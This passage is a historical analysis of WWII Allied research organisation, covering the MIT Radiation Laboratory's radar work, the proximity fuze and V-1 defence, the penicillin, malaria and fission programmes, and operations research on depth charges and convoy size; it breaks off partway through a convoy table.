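By the time the night fighter radar was making progress, Britain had less need for it. The Luftwaffe had largely stopped bombing the country in May 1941, and in July a physicist from TRE came to ask the laboratory to concentrate on radar against U-boats instead. DuBridge began to wind down the night fighter project, which had been the laboratory's first priority. The magnetrons, switches and receivers were just as useful in the new sets, so the laboratory did not have to start again. This is a good reason to judge such an organisation by the skills and parts it has built up rather than by whether it finishes the device it set out to make.

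### Components and systems

DuBridge had half expected the laboratory to close in 1942, but after the attack on Pearl Harbor he sold his house in Rochester. He estimated that the laboratory would need 3,000 people, six times as many as it had, to cover engineering, emergency production, installation, training and maintenance as well as research. Some industrial members of the Microwave Committee objected that the laboratory was moving into work that belonged to companies. Loomis argued successfully that it had to see its inventions through to use.

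The staff then disagreed about how to organise so many people. Bowen, drawing on TRE's experience, wanted three independent units for ground, ship and airborne radar, each making its own components. This would have kept each unit close to the people who used its sets, but all three might have had to solve the same receiver problem. The component researchers wanted to stay together and keep hearing how their parts performed in practice. In March 1942 DuBridge had some divisions develop components for the whole laboratory and others build complete systems for aircraft, for ground and ship use, or for aiming guns. The system groups depended on the component groups, which caused friction but spread improvements quickly, because a better receiver could go into every new set.

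A steering committee met weekly to set priorities and left the details to the research teams. The laboratory's staff studied the progress of the war and tried to guess what equipment the forces would need, without waiting to be asked. They often had to work hard to persuade the forces to accept it. By early 1945 about fifty officers were visiting the laboratory every day.

The laboratory's staff passed 1,000 by the end of 1942 and reached 3,897 in August 1945, including about 1,200 scientists and engineers. Women made up 36 per cent of the workforce, partly because the draft had taken so many male technicians and draughtsmen. Sixty-nine academic institutions had people there. Most of the researchers were physicists, but the laboratory also hired people from music, anthropology and architecture.

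### Aiming guns automatically

The gun-laying radar is the best documented of the three original projects, and it shows how long each stage could take. An anti-aircraft shell might take 15 seconds to reach a bomber, which at 250 miles an hour covers about a mile in that time, so gunners have to aim well ahead of the aircraft. To calculate where to aim, a machine called a director needs a steady and very accurate record of where the aircraft has been. At a range of 8 kilometres, an error of one degree misplaces the aircraft by 140 metres.

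The US Army's existing set, the SCR-268, used waves about a metre and a half long and could not aim guns accurately enough without help. A 10-centimetre radar had a much narrower beam, but it was still about four degrees wide. To locate aircraft more precisely than that, the laboratory used conical scanning, in which the beam points slightly to one side of the antenna's axis and spins around it many times a second. If the aircraft is exactly on the axis, the echo stays equally strong all the way round. If the aircraft is to the left, the echo strengthens each time the beam swings left and weakens each time it swings right. The timing of the change shows which way to turn the antenna, and its size shows how far.

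Conical scanning was not exclusive to the Allies, as the German engineer Wilhelm Runge had developed it by 1938. The Rad Lab added automatic tracking, in which changes in the echo drove motors that turned the antenna until the echo was steady again. British gun-laying sets relied on operators to steer the antenna, and Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) reports that some people doubted a machine could do it. British and Canadian teams chose a simpler microwave set that they hoped to have in use by 1942, which seems consistent with Watson-Watt's preference for the third-best design.

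Loomis proposed automatic tracking in October 1940. On 31 May 1941 the team demonstrated it on the roof, using a bomber's gun turret with a camera in place of the guns. The turret followed a light aircraft, and the photographs showed that it had stayed on target. In June DuBridge approved buying a truck, and Ivan Getting's group began fitting the radar into it. The truck was meant for further research, but the Army was interested enough to test it as a weapon.

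Trials began in New Jersey that November but were interrupted by Pearl Harbor. The formal tests took place at Fort Monroe, Virginia, in February 1942, with the radar feeding an electronic director from Bell Laboratories. Over about sixty runs, the typical error was about twenty yards in distance and less than a thousandth of a radian in angle, or less than 8 metres at a range of 8 kilometres. Guns controlled by the radar shot down towed targets with as few as eight rounds. On 2 April the Signal Corps ordered 1,256 sets and named the production model the SCR-584.

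The first operational SCR-584 radar set arrived in May 1943, and Allied forces first used the system in combat in February 1944 at Anzio, their beachhead south of Rome.

| Stage | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to automatic tracking on the roof | October 1940 to May 1941 | 8 |
| Truck prototype, trials and first order | June 1941 to April 1942 | 10 |
| Order to first delivery | April 1942 to May 1943 | 13 |
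| First delivery to first combat | May 1943 to February 1944 | 9 |

The laboratory research took about eight of the forty months before the SCR-584 reached Anzio. If the physicists had worked twice as fast, the radar would have arrived only about four months sooner, assuming nothing else changed. More than half of the forty months passed after the Army placed its order. The SCR-584 was unusually complicated, so a simpler set might have spent a smaller share of the time in the factory.

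A secret Signal Corps report from August 1943, reproduced in InfoAge's *Radio Set SCR-584* (1943), documents some of the delay. The Army had revised its requirements in December 1942, eight months after ordering the sets. In August the first production models from General Electric and Westinghouse were still in approval tests in North Carolina. The Signal Corps laboratory wanted to test one new set from each company every month until November, in case quality slipped. It was also planning a lighter version, because the equipment and its housing weighed about 5,900 pounds, too much for the trailer the Army planned to use.

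The delay mattered because the older SCR-268 remained the mainstay of American anti-aircraft batteries through 1944, and the Germans had learned to jam it. APS reports that the SCR-584 caught them unprepared at Anzio, presumably because its waves were much shorter than those their jammers covered. The set was slow to move. According to FortWiki's *SCR 584*, it weighed ten tons, and thirteen men needed two hours to get approximate readings from it and four more hours to align it accurately.

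The Rad Lab designed the radar, but tests and corrections by the Army's laboratory in New Jersey were a large part of getting it into use. Several groups have claimed the credit. A local newspaper article, *Camp Evans-developed radar key at Anzio, Italy* (Carl, 2004), credits the Army laboratory, while the Los Angeles Times' *Lee Davenport dies at 95; physicist developed WWII radar device* (2011) credits a Rad Lab physicist.

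Davenport went to Wales in 1944 to waterproof nineteen of the trailers so they could go ashore in Normandy. He told the Greenwich Sentinel that guns directed by the SCR-584 had shot down about a thousand German aircraft. That figure is one participant's estimate, and part of the credit belongs to the guns, directors and crews. The radar later helped defend England against flying bombs.

### From the laboratory bench to the factory

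At first the laboratory thought production would be fairly simple. Researchers would build a working model on the bench, hand it to a company and move on to something else. But a company could copy every part of the model and still produce a set that performed badly.

The August 1943 report describes one such fault. Rad Lab staff visiting General Electric's plant found that a tube in the receiver was oscillating by itself at about 220 million cycles a second in several of the new sets. This produced a false signal in the circuits that kept the antenna on target. The remedy was to add small resistors and to run one wire around the other side of a tube socket. At such frequencies, a short wire acts as a coil and two neighbouring wires act as a capacitor, so the path of a wire, which a circuit diagram doesn't show, can decide whether the circuit works. The people who built the first model might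 have placed that wire correctly without knowing that it mattered.

Very few companies had the facilities or experience to make microwave equipment, and those that did were busy with other war contracts, according to Gross and Sampat, who draw on the laboratory's official history. Hundreds of subcontractors made the parts. A maker of car locks supplied sections of waveguide, the metal pipe that carries microwaves, and a car manufacturer built precision antenna mounts. The laboratory had to teach these firms what the parts were for, help them design special tools and test equipment, and arrange small practice orders before the large ones. Some firms also had to invent new ways to pack the finished equipment.

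The laboratory and the manufacturers gradually worked out a better method. A company sent its engineers to the Rad Lab to learn about the device and prepare the drawings. They built and tested prototypes before anyone set up a production line. The company, the laboratory and the Army or Navy met often to settle the design, the schedule, the subcontractors and the performance required of each part. In the last years of the war, manufacturers' engineers often worked on a project from start to finish, and the researchers followed it into the factory. Together they could find problems before production began, while the design was still easy to change.

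The laboratory lost some research time while its physicists were at factories, but this was probably worthwhile given the thirteen months between the SCR-584's order and its first delivery.

### Small batches and field work

Even a well-run factory needed many months to start production. Military research groups considered their job done once they had demonstrated a device, and the purchasing agencies did not want equipment that was not yet standard. The Rad Lab's crash programmes filled the gap with small batches, which a model shop called the Research Construction Company made almost by hand. NDRC authorised the shop in September 1941. That December, ten days after Pearl Harbor, the Signal Corps ordered fifty sets of a ground radar called the SCR-582. Five of them went into action in the North African landings of November 1942, the first microwave ground radars to see combat.

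In the summer of 1943 General Electric received an order for 100 sets of the Microwave Early Warning radar, a 66-tonne system that could detect aircraft 300 kilometres away. The company did not expect to deliver any before early 1945, so the Rad Lab built five by hand, and these were the only sets available during the war. The first reached the coast of Devon in January 1944. On 20 March, before the station had its communications equipment, trainee operators noticed a formation far out over the Atlantic. The aircraft were fourteen lost American bombers with 140 men aboard, preparing to come down in the sea. Controllers gave the pilots their position and guided them home.

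Batches like these were too small to equip a whole army, but they let a few units use a new radar a year or so early and report its faults. Between 1943 and 1945 they were worth a little over $30 million in total, about 1 per cent of what the American forces spent on radar.

In the autumn of 1943 the Rad Lab opened a British branch at Malvern, next to TRE, to look after sets that had gone out before full testing. The branch did little original research. Most of its roughly 100 staff worked at air bases, where they installed new equipment, tracked down faults and made modifications. ETHW's *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape* recounts how Tape, a physicist who had worked on radar displays and training devices at MIT, moved to the British branch in 1944 and helped to connect radar with bombing systems. After the liberation of Paris, the branch opened a base there to support the advancing armies. A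 similar Pacific branch was still getting ready when Japan surrendered.

### What the laboratory produced

Gross and Sampat credit the Rad Lab with supporting research and development on more than 100 radar systems. The Office of the Secretary of Defense puts the number at 150, and the difference may depend on whether one counts variants separately. By 1945 the American armed forces had bought more than $3 billion of radar, including long-wave sets that the Army and Navy had developed without the Rad Lab. MIT Lincoln Laboratory values the equipment that industry built to Rad Lab designs at $1.5 billion, and another estimate is about $1.35 billion, so the Rad Lab's share was about half or a little less.

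For every dollar of the Rad Lab's own contracts, the country spent another thirteen to fifteen building the equipment. A country with an equally good laboratory but much less industry could not have got the same benefit from it.

DuBridge's 1946 account, *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory*, describes the laboratory's work as a joint effort with British government and industrial laboratories, American military laboratories and many American companies. A separate laboratory at Harvard worked on countermeasures.

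Some of the laboratory's inventions came from people watching one another's work. In August 1941 the physicist Luis Alvarez, who was also a pilot, watched the gun-laying radar on the roof track an aircraft. He reasoned that a radar accurate enough to help shoot down an aircraft could also guide one to a runway in fog. The first tests failed because the radar sometimes locked on to the aircraft's reflection in the ground and showed the aircraft below the runway. Alvarez and Loomis replaced it with three radars. One was used to manage traffic, and the other two used 3-centimetre waves in narrow, fan-shaped beams to measure an approaching aircraft's height and direction. A controller on the ground then talked the pilot down by radio, so the aircraft needed no special equipment. The system passed its field tests in England in 1943, before the gun-laying radar had been used in combat.

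## Did the same organisation work on problems other than radar?

OSRD also worked on proximity fuzes for shells, penicillin, antimalarial drugs and atomic fission. All of these started from existing ideas or discoveries, and OSRD's job was to develop them, test them or help get enough of them made. This range matters because radar could have been a special case. Britain supplied the cavity magnetron, physicists already understood how radio echoes worked, and one large laboratory did most of the American research. If OSRD had succeeded only with radar, its record might owe more to one lucky invention than to a general ability to innovate.

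### A fuze that sensed its target

An anti-aircraft shell rarely hits an aircraft directly, so it has to explode close enough for its fragments to do the damage. Gunners used time fuzes, which set off the shell a chosen number of seconds after firing. A shell moving at 600 metres a second covers 60 metres in a tenth of a second, so a small timing error wasted the shell. Setting the fuze also slowed the gun. General Frederick Pile, who commanded Britain's anti-aircraft guns, reported in The London Gazette (1947) that an automatic fuze-setter introduced in 1943 made the 3.7-inch gun fire about 50 per cent faster, and that later models raised the rate by more than 250 per cent.

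The proximity fuze removed the need to set a time. It was a tiny radio transmitter and receiver in the shell that sent out waves as the shell flew, and a nearby aircraft reflected some of them. Because the shell and the aircraft were moving relative to each other, the echo came back at a slightly different frequency from the outgoing wave, and the two combined into a slow beat. The beat grew stronger as the shell got closer, and triggered the explosion when it reached a certain strength.

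OSRD gave the proximity fuze its own section, led by the new Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. By the summer of 1944, American factories were mass-producing the fuzes.

### The defence against the V-1

Germany fired its first V-1 flying bombs at London on 13 June 1944, a week after the Normandy landings. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft packed with explosive. From the middle of June about 100 a day came within reach of the defences, and roughly half of those that crossed the coast got through to Greater London. The bombs killed about 3,000 people in the first month, according to a later despatch in The London Gazette by Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded the air defences.

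A V-1 flew straight and couldn't dodge, which should have made it an easy target. But it came over at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, too high for the light guns and so low that it crossed the heavy guns' field of view before their crews could aim properly. In the first five weeks the guns destroyed only 9 per cent of the bombs that the defenders observed, while fighters destroyed nearly a third. (These shares come from the totals in *The Flying-Bomb Offensive*, an appendix to the British official history.)

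Most of the heavy guns were on the North Downs, a line of hills south of London. Planners had chosen the site because folds in the ground would shield the guns' radar from German jamming. By June, Allied bombing had put the jammers out of action, and the hills now only produced unwanted echoes. The gunners also had to stop firing whenever a fighter chased a bomb into their area. They couldn't use proximity fuzes so far inland, because a shell that missed might explode among houses.

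On the morning of 13 July Air Commodore G. H. Ambler, one of Hill's staff officers, proposed moving all the guns to the coast. Robert Watson-Watt, the radar pioneer, had independently reached much the same conclusion. Hill gave the order that evening without consulting the Air Staff, who told him he would be held responsible for the result. The move involved 23,000 men and women, and the heavy guns were in action on the coast by dawn on 17 July.

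There the gunners could use the new equipment together. The SCR-584, the Rad Lab's gun-laying radar, followed the bomb automatically. An American predictor, as the British called a gun director, calculated where to aim, and the proximity fuze set off the shell when it came close to the bomb. Hill had been waiting for the radar and predictors since February. They began to arrive only in late June, and the crews then had to learn how to use them.

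*The Flying Bomb*, a chapter of the official history, gives the share of observed bombs that guns, fighters and balloons together destroyed in several weeks of the campaign.

| Period in 1944 | Share of observed bombs destroyed |
|---|---|
| Week before 6 July | 41% |
| 6 to 13 July | 57% |
| First week with the guns on the coast | 50% |
| Third week of August | 74% |
| Fourth week of August | 62% |
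| Last days of the attack from France | 83% |

The rate fell just after the move because the new gun belt cut the fighters' area in two and the gunners were still settling in. The 57 per cent also overstated the defenders' usual performance, since good weather and a lighter attack had helped them that week. *Flying Bomb Attacks* (Otago Daily Times, 1944) reports a statement by Duncan Sandys, who chaired the government's flying bomb committee, that the share of bombs entering the gun belt that the guns shot down rose from 17 per cent in the first week on the coast to 74 per cent in the last. On 28 August the defenders destroyed 90 of the 97 bombs that approached, 65 of them with guns, and only four reached London.

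We estimate that if the success rates of the first five weeks had continued after the changes, the defenders would have destroyed about 1,600 of the 3,791 bombs they observed between 16 July and 5 September. They destroyed 2,222. The guns brought down about 860 more than they would have at the old rate, and the fighters about 350 fewer. A thicker balloon barrage accounts for most of the remaining difference.

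According to the official history, the move was the largest single contribution, ahead of the new radar and predictors and the crews' growing skill. I would not divide the credit much more finely, because the gunners could use the fuze only after the move.

By March 1945, when Germany fired a last series of V-1s from the Netherlands, the guns were destroying about 70 per cent of them. Hill was able to send most of the fighters he had set aside back to other duties.

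But the defenders gained the upper hand only in August, and Allied armies captured the launching areas at the beginning of September. According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *London's Defence* (1945), Pile said after the war that London had been lucky the attacks did not start six months earlier, when the new equipment "was not even in production".

### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mould produced a substance, penicillin, that stopped bacteria from growing. A decade later, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain purified it in their laboratory at Oxford, but they could not make enough for human trials or persuade British drug companies to do so in wartime. In 1941 Florey went to the United States for help. Existing sulfa drugs were toxic and did little for many battlefield infections, so OSRD's medical committee agreed to support penicillin.

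The committee backed both chemists trying to make penicillin artificially and manufacturers trying to get more of it from the mould. Gross and Sampat explain that the two approaches presented quite different problems. Chemists had to work out the structure of the molecule before they could synthesise it, while manufacturers had to find a way to produce the existing natural drug in quantity.

Merck, Pfizer and the other firms that OSRD approached in late 1941 were reluctant to invest in natural penicillin. They would have to pay for their own production research, and since penicillin was a known molecule, they could patent little except the manufacturing process. OSRD passed technical information between the firms, helped them get scarce equipment and negotiated antitrust waivers so that they could cooperate. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, worked on increasing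 the penicillin yield. HistoryNet credits much of the later growth in production to deep fermentation, in which the mould grows throughout a large tank rather than only on the surface of a shallow layer of liquid.

In 1942 the firms made about 40 million units of penicillin a month, enough for about forty patients at roughly a million units each. OSRD collected the drug from the manufacturers, and a committee of the National Research Council gave it to hospitals free in return for detailed case reports, eventually on more than 10,000 patients. The good results persuaded the armed forces to adopt it widely. The War Production Board, which controlled American industry's access to materials, then recruited 20 firms to make penicillin on a large scale.

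Gross and Sampat put monthly penicillin output at 425 million units in December 1943, but this date is almost certainly wrong. Oorlogsbronnen's *U.S. increases penicillin production* (1945), an archived press caption, gives the same figure for June 1943. TIME's *Penicillin Production* reported 100 billion units for May 1944, 250 times as much as a year earlier, which implies 400 million for May 1943. HistoryNet gives a total of 21 billion units for 1943, but twelve months at 425 million would come to only about 5 billion.

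Penicillin output reached 117.5 billion units in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. If the starting figure, enough for some 425 patients a month, dates from June 1943, production grew about 1,500-fold in two years, to enough for 650,000 patients a month. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1. Manufacturers had 2.3 million doses ready for the Normandy landings, according to National Geographic's *How World War II put penicillin into every pharmacy*.

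The attempt to synthesise penicillin failed, although some scientists had promised results within months. Nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture took part. The chemistry was harder than the researchers expected, they struggled to get enough penicillin to study, and the British and American teams did not share enough information. TIME reported in 1944 that Florey still saw progress towards synthesis, but OSRD closed the programme once the natural drug was plentiful.

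The failed programme may also have delayed the successful one. Some companies reportedly hesitated to build fermentation plants because a cheap synthetic drug could have made them worthless. However, chemists later used what they had learned to develop the semi-synthetic penicillins of the 1950s.

Penicillin is better evidence for the Allied system as a whole than for OSRD alone. British researchers showed what the drug could do, and OSRD mostly left large-scale production to the War Production Board and the manufacturers.

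### Malaria

Much of the war took place in malarial regions. General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded Allied forces in the south-west Pacific, complained that for every division facing the enemy he might have to count on a second in hospital with malaria and a third recovering from it. The standard treatment was quinine, which came from cinchona bark. When Japan captured Java in 1942, the United States lost nearly all its quinine supply.

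A substitute, atabrine, already existed. The German company I.G. Farben had developed it before the war, and American firms could make it. But soldiers didn't want to take it, because the American version upset their stomachs, discoloured their skin and was said to make them less virile. Nobody knew whether these effects came from the drug itself or from a difference in how the American firms made it.

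OSRD's medical committee paid for research on the malaria drug atabrine and began searching for a better drug. Chemists at universities and companies made or supplied compounds, and other laboratories screened them in infected animals. The most promising went on to human trials. By the end of the war, researchers had tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in people. A central survey recorded the results and circulated them among the laboratories.

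Firms worried about revealing commercial secrets, so they could submit some compounds to the survey in confidence. Bush wanted more disclosure than the programme's leader, William Mansfield Clark, was willing to demand. More than 100 firms and institutions eventually supplied information, though many of the firms never signed a formal contract.

Some of OSRD's medical trials used prisoners and people in institutions, which would not be allowed today. The agency could get results quickly partly because the rules protecting test subjects were much weaker.

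Atabrine was the drug that worked in the field. In 1943 researchers concluded that it was safe and effective, and MacArthur in effect ordered his troops to take it. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944. The timing fits the order, but we can't tell from this how much of the fall was due to the drug and how much to other measures, such as mosquito control. Chloroquine, the best new drug to come out of the screening, arrived too late for the war but became one of the most important malaria treatments afterwards.

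The research helped during the war mainly by settling doubts about a German drug that the Allies already had. This was less impressive than discovering a new drug, but the army needed those doubts settled in 1943.

### Atomic fission

Physicists discovered in the late 1930s that a uranium nucleus could split, a process called fission, and release energy, and that one split might set off others in a chain reaction. Roosevelt appointed a committee in 1939 to study fission, and it became part of NDRC in 1940. NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether fission had any military value, so they asked a panel of physicists who weren't closely involved to review it. The panel recommended a "strongly intensified effort" but expected useful results to take years. Even after NDRC tripled the budget, it was spending only a few hundred thousand dollars.

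In October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, though the evidence came only from laboratory experiments. Roosevelt told him to go ahead. After Pearl Harbor the work became much more urgent, because the military feared that Germany was also trying to build one.

The main obstacle to building a bomb was getting the material for it. A bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which had to be made from uranium in a reactor. By May 1942 OSRD was supporting three ways of separating uranium and two kinds of reactor, with research centred at Columbia, Berkeley and Chicago. Nobody could tell which would work on an industrial scale. The scientists in charge proposed starting pilot plants for all five before they had proved any of them, and Bush and Conant sent the plan to Roosevelt and suggested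 that the Army handle the construction.

The Chicago group produced the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942. The reaction proved the principle, but that reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb. OSRD dropped one of the separation methods by the following spring and one of the reactor designs soon afterwards, leaving three methods.

On 1 May 1943 OSRD transferred its fission contracts to the Army's Manhattan Project, under Brigadier General Leslie Groves. By then OSRD had signed more than 100 fission contracts worth $19 million, compared with $28 million spent on radar. The remaining problems were mostly in engineering and production, and Groves brought in industrial companies to run the plants. Bush and Conant stayed on as advisers.

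The war with Germany had been the main reason for hurrying the project, but the first atomic bomb test took place on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered. The United States used atomic bombs against Japan in August.

### Paying for rival methods

Suppose that each of five methods independently has a 40 per cent chance of working in time. A government that backs one method has a 40 per cent chance of success. If it backs all five, the chance that they all fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, so its chance of success is about 92 per cent. With n methods that each have a chance p, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

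The first method in this example adds 40 percentage points and the fifth only about 5, so the fifth is worth paying for only if failure or delay would do great harm. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, argue that this is often true in a crisis, when spending too little on research can do far more harm than spending too much.

The formula is too optimistic for fission, because the five methods shared some risks. If a bomb had turned out to be impossible, all the plants would have been useless. Rival methods also need the same scientists, who were scarcer than money. And as the penicillin manufacturers found, the prospect of a rival method succeeding can discourage people from investing in the one that eventually works.

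OSRD bet on several unproven principles at once for some problems but not for others. There was less need to do so for radar once the Rad Lab had the magnetron, because its engineers could then make better radar by improving one set after another.

### Common features and failures

OSRD organised research differently depending on the problem. The parts of a radar set have to work together, so it made sense for most of the researchers to be in one place. Chemists could test thousands of malaria drugs separately, so that work was spread across the country. Gross and Sampat see this as a general rule: OSRD concentrated work on complex systems and dispersed work on problems that could be divided. If so, part of the agency's skill was recognising that the Rad Lab's model didn't suit every problem.

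The programmes all dealt with needs that the armed forces recognised as urgent. Army and Navy representatives sat on the malaria board, for example, and could tell researchers which problems mattered in the field. As with radar, OSRD stayed involved after the laboratory stage, but it gave up control when a project needed a much larger organisation.

I think this is good evidence of a general capacity. A single discovery like the magnetron can't explain progress in both electronics and medicine, especially as the medical committee had only about a tenth of NDRC's budget. But these are some of OSRD's most famous programmes, so they probably make its success rate look better than it was. Its research produced nearly 8,000 inventions and about 3,000 patents, but we can't tell from these totals how many were useful in the war.

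Some problems were not solved in time. In September 1944 Germany began firing the V-2, a long-range rocket, at London. Pile suggested firing salvoes of shells into the path of an incoming rocket to try to set it off in the air. Rickard (2011) reports in *General Frederick Alfred Pile, 1884-1976* that estimates of the chance of success ranged from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and that Pile never had enough warning to try it. Pile told readers of the Greymouth Evening Star that when the war ended "we were still scratching our heads about V2."

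## How did operations research improve weapons already in use?

Scientists in operations research looked for better ways to use the weapons, ships and aircraft that the forces already had. The field grew out of the pre-war effort to make sense of conflicting radar plots. It involved far fewer scientists than the programmes described so far, most of which aimed to supply a new device or drug that then took months or years to reach the forces.

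*Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) illustrates the approach with an analyst on his first day at a new command, who noticed soldiers queuing to clean their mess kits after a meal. They had two tubs for washing and two for rinsing, although washing took three times as long. He suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. If a rinse takes one minute and a wash takes three, the old arrangement handles two soldiers every three minutes and leaves the rinsing tubs idle two-thirds of the time. The new one handles three soldiers in the same time. On most days the queue disappeared. The change needed no new equipment, and the analyst had suggested it to someone with the authority to make it.

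Philip Morse, a physicist, and George Kimball, a chemist, had helped lead the US Navy's wartime research group. They advised analysts to begin by measuring an operation roughly, to within a factor of three, and comparing the result with the theoretical best. If the two were within a factor of three, refining the details would probably achieve little. Usually the gap was much wider, often because of a single fault such as poor training or a badly chosen setting, and correcting that fault could multiply the results several times.

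### Scientists at headquarters

Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, asked to keep the civilians who had watched his air exercises in 1939. According to the Air Ministry history, he wanted civilians in an operational headquarters because only two or three RAF officers knew much about radar, and technical officers tended to be more interested in the equipment than in how it changed the fighting. The civilians could also tell their old laboratory what the command needed next.

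Patrick Blackett, a physicist on the Tizard Committee, took the idea to other parts of the armed forces. He had fought at the Battle of Jutland in the First World War, according to *Blackett's War*, McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's book of the same name. Blackett formed a research group at the Army's Anti-Aircraft Command in September 1940. In March 1941 he became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that protected shipping, and in January 1942 he moved to the Admiralty to direct naval operational research.

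His section at Coastal Command never had more than about 25 members, but six of them were or later became Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. It left routine statistics to a separate office. E. J. Williams, another physicist, took over when Blackett left. (He was not the E. C. Williams who had worked on the radar plots.)

A paper by Blackett inspired the US Navy to start a similar group in April 1942, under Morse. The Navy showed Morse's team a room full of reports on encounters with submarines, but the scientists chose to spend a week working out a mathematical theory of how to search for a submarine before reading them. McCue sees this as a national difference, in which the British looked for patterns in the data and explained them later, if at all, while the Americans started with a theory. The contrast is probably too neat, since in March 1942 Williams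 also wrote out equations for finding U-boats. INFORMS's *The Origins of OR*, a guide from the field's professional society, describes much of the wartime work as gathering data and doing basic statistics, with search theory among the more mathematical parts.

When Morse's team read the reports, they suspected that many were wrong and got permission to visit the air units. One pilot told them, "I didn't think anyone ever read those damned reports," according to HistoryNet. The team explained to crews which facts mattered and why. Over its lifetime, the group spent more than a third of its effort in the field.

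Antisubmarine crews had little chance to learn from their own experience, because a crew might fly for months and attack only one submarine in the whole war. Morse concluded that the only way to find the best tactics was to compare the reports of all the attacks. Morse and Kimball also distrusted the opinions of experienced men, because people remember exciting events and forget the rest.

The analysts often found better questions than the forces gave them. Officers tended to ask how to do an accepted task better, while an analyst with all the records could ask whether it was the right task. In *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, McCue (1990) reports Blackett's observation that the research groups had usually identified the most important problems before the forces' staffs raised them. A good question usually depended on choosing what to measure, and McCue argues that later military analysts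 have rarely made that choice as well as the wartime groups did.

### Depth charges

Aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, which exploded at a depth that the aircrew could not change during the attack. The standard 250-pound charge was likely to sink a submarine only if it exploded within about 15 to 20 feet. Early in the war, aircrews used a one-second delay or set the charges to explode at a depth of 100 to 150 feet.

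A U-boat's lookouts usually saw the aircraft coming, and on average the boat had been out of sight for 50 seconds when the aircraft arrived. Planners chose the deep setting for depth charges by estimating how far down a boat could dive in that time.

Williams analysed the attacks up to August 1941. Crews had definitely sunk a U-boat in about 1 per cent of them, probably sunk one in another 2.5 per cent, and done some damage in a further 15 per cent.

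The planners knew that a diving submarine also moved horizontally in ways they could not predict, so they advised crews to spread their charges widely. But the area where the U-boat might be was far too large for a few charges to cover. A U-boat could make about eight knots under water, or 13.5 feet a second, so in 50 seconds it could travel up to 675 feet in a direction that the crew could not see. Even a charge that exploded at the right depth would almost certainly be too far away. If the U-boat was still on the surface, the crew knew where to aim, but a charge that exploded 100 feet below it was harmless. The depth setting therefore ruined the attacks that had a good chance of success.

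Williams found that in about 40 per cent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. He estimated that such a boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had dived earlier. If each early diver counts as 1 and each of the others as 10, a hundred attacks are worth 60 plus 400, so about 87 per cent of the possible successes came from the 40 per cent of attacks in which the U-boat was at or near the surface. The remedy was to set the charges for those attacks and give up on the rest.

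Coastal Command could not apply the remedy at once. According to the Air Ministry, the existing charges could not explode at less than 100 feet, and a firing mechanism that worked at 25 feet did not appear until July 1942. Morse and Kimball instead say that crews spent about a year using 50 feet as a compromise, and that the change to 25 feet required only a new setting. If the Air Ministry is right, the gain required a small piece of new hardware, which took most of a year to arrive.

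Accounts of the improvement also differ. Morse and Kimball report a calculation that going from 50 feet to 25 would at least triple the chance of success, and that the actual improvement was more than twofold within a few months. HistoryNet says the American change from 75 feet to 25 immediately made attacks five times as deadly. The figure of a little more than two is the most believable, because Morse and Kimball had the records and reported no larger gain, though they had every reason to.

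The chance of sinking a visible U-boat in an attack rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944. A doubling or tripling from the new depth setting would account for a rise to between 4 and 9 per cent. Several other changes contributed to the rest, including charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive, which crews began to receive in April 1942. Williams's section had pressed for better explosives because the volume of water in which a charge is deadly grows with the cube of the radius, so a 20 per cent larger radius makes that volume 73 per cent larger.

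Another improvement came from photographs of the attacks. They showed that crews were dropping their charges 50 to 60 yards from the right place along the line of flight, although the crews believed they were usually within about 20 yards. The charges tended to land about 60 yards ahead of the U-boat's conning tower, because instructors had put so much stress on allowing for the boat's forward movement.

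The photographs showed that aim mattered more than the bigger bombs the Air Staff at Coastal Command then wanted or the larger number of small ones the scientists wanted. They also led the section to recommend dropping the charges 100 feet apart instead of 36. At the old spacing, six charges dropped in a row across a submarine's path cover 180 feet, so an error of 55 yards, or 165 feet, can put all six on the same side of the hull. At the new spacing they cover 500 feet. This leaves wider gaps between explosions, but the section calculated that the proportion of attacks that sank a U-boat would rise from 19 to 26 per cent. Coastal Command adopted the new spacing in March 1943.

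### The size of convoys

While studying how well ships and aircraft protected convoys, Blackett found that the number of ships sunk was almost the same whatever the size of the convoy, so large convoys lost a smaller share of their ships. The Royal Navy had preferred small convoys, and it seemed reckless to offer a pack of U-boats a larger target. By Blackett's account, convoys of fewer than 40 ships averaged 32 ships and lost 2.5 per cent of them, or about 0.8 ships per convoy. Larger convoys averaged 54 ships and lost 1.1 per cent, or about 0.6 ships per convoy.

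Morse and Kimball found the same pattern in attacks on North Atlantic convoys in 1941 and 1942. The largest convoys in their data were nearly three times the size of the smallest, but U-boats sank about the same number of ships per attack. The average numbers of escorts and U-boats were fairly constant across convoy sizes, so they did not explain the result. Losses rose in proportion to the number of U-boats in the pack and fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of escorts.

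The correct measure was therefore the percentage of ships lost rather than the number lost in each attack. If a pack sinks five ships, it destroys a sixth of a convoy of 30 but only a twelfth of a convoy of 60. Larger convoys also meant fewer convoys for the U-boats to find. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of the US Navy's 1946 study of antisubmarine warfare, points out that a submarine had to find the convoy rather than each ship in it.

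Another analyst later explained why large convoys were also easier to protect. Merchant ships fill a convoy's area, while escorts guard its edge. In a roughly circular convoy, each ship might occupy a fifth of a square mile.

| Arrangement | Area of each convoy | Perimeter of each convoy | Escorts per convoy | Perimeter per escort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
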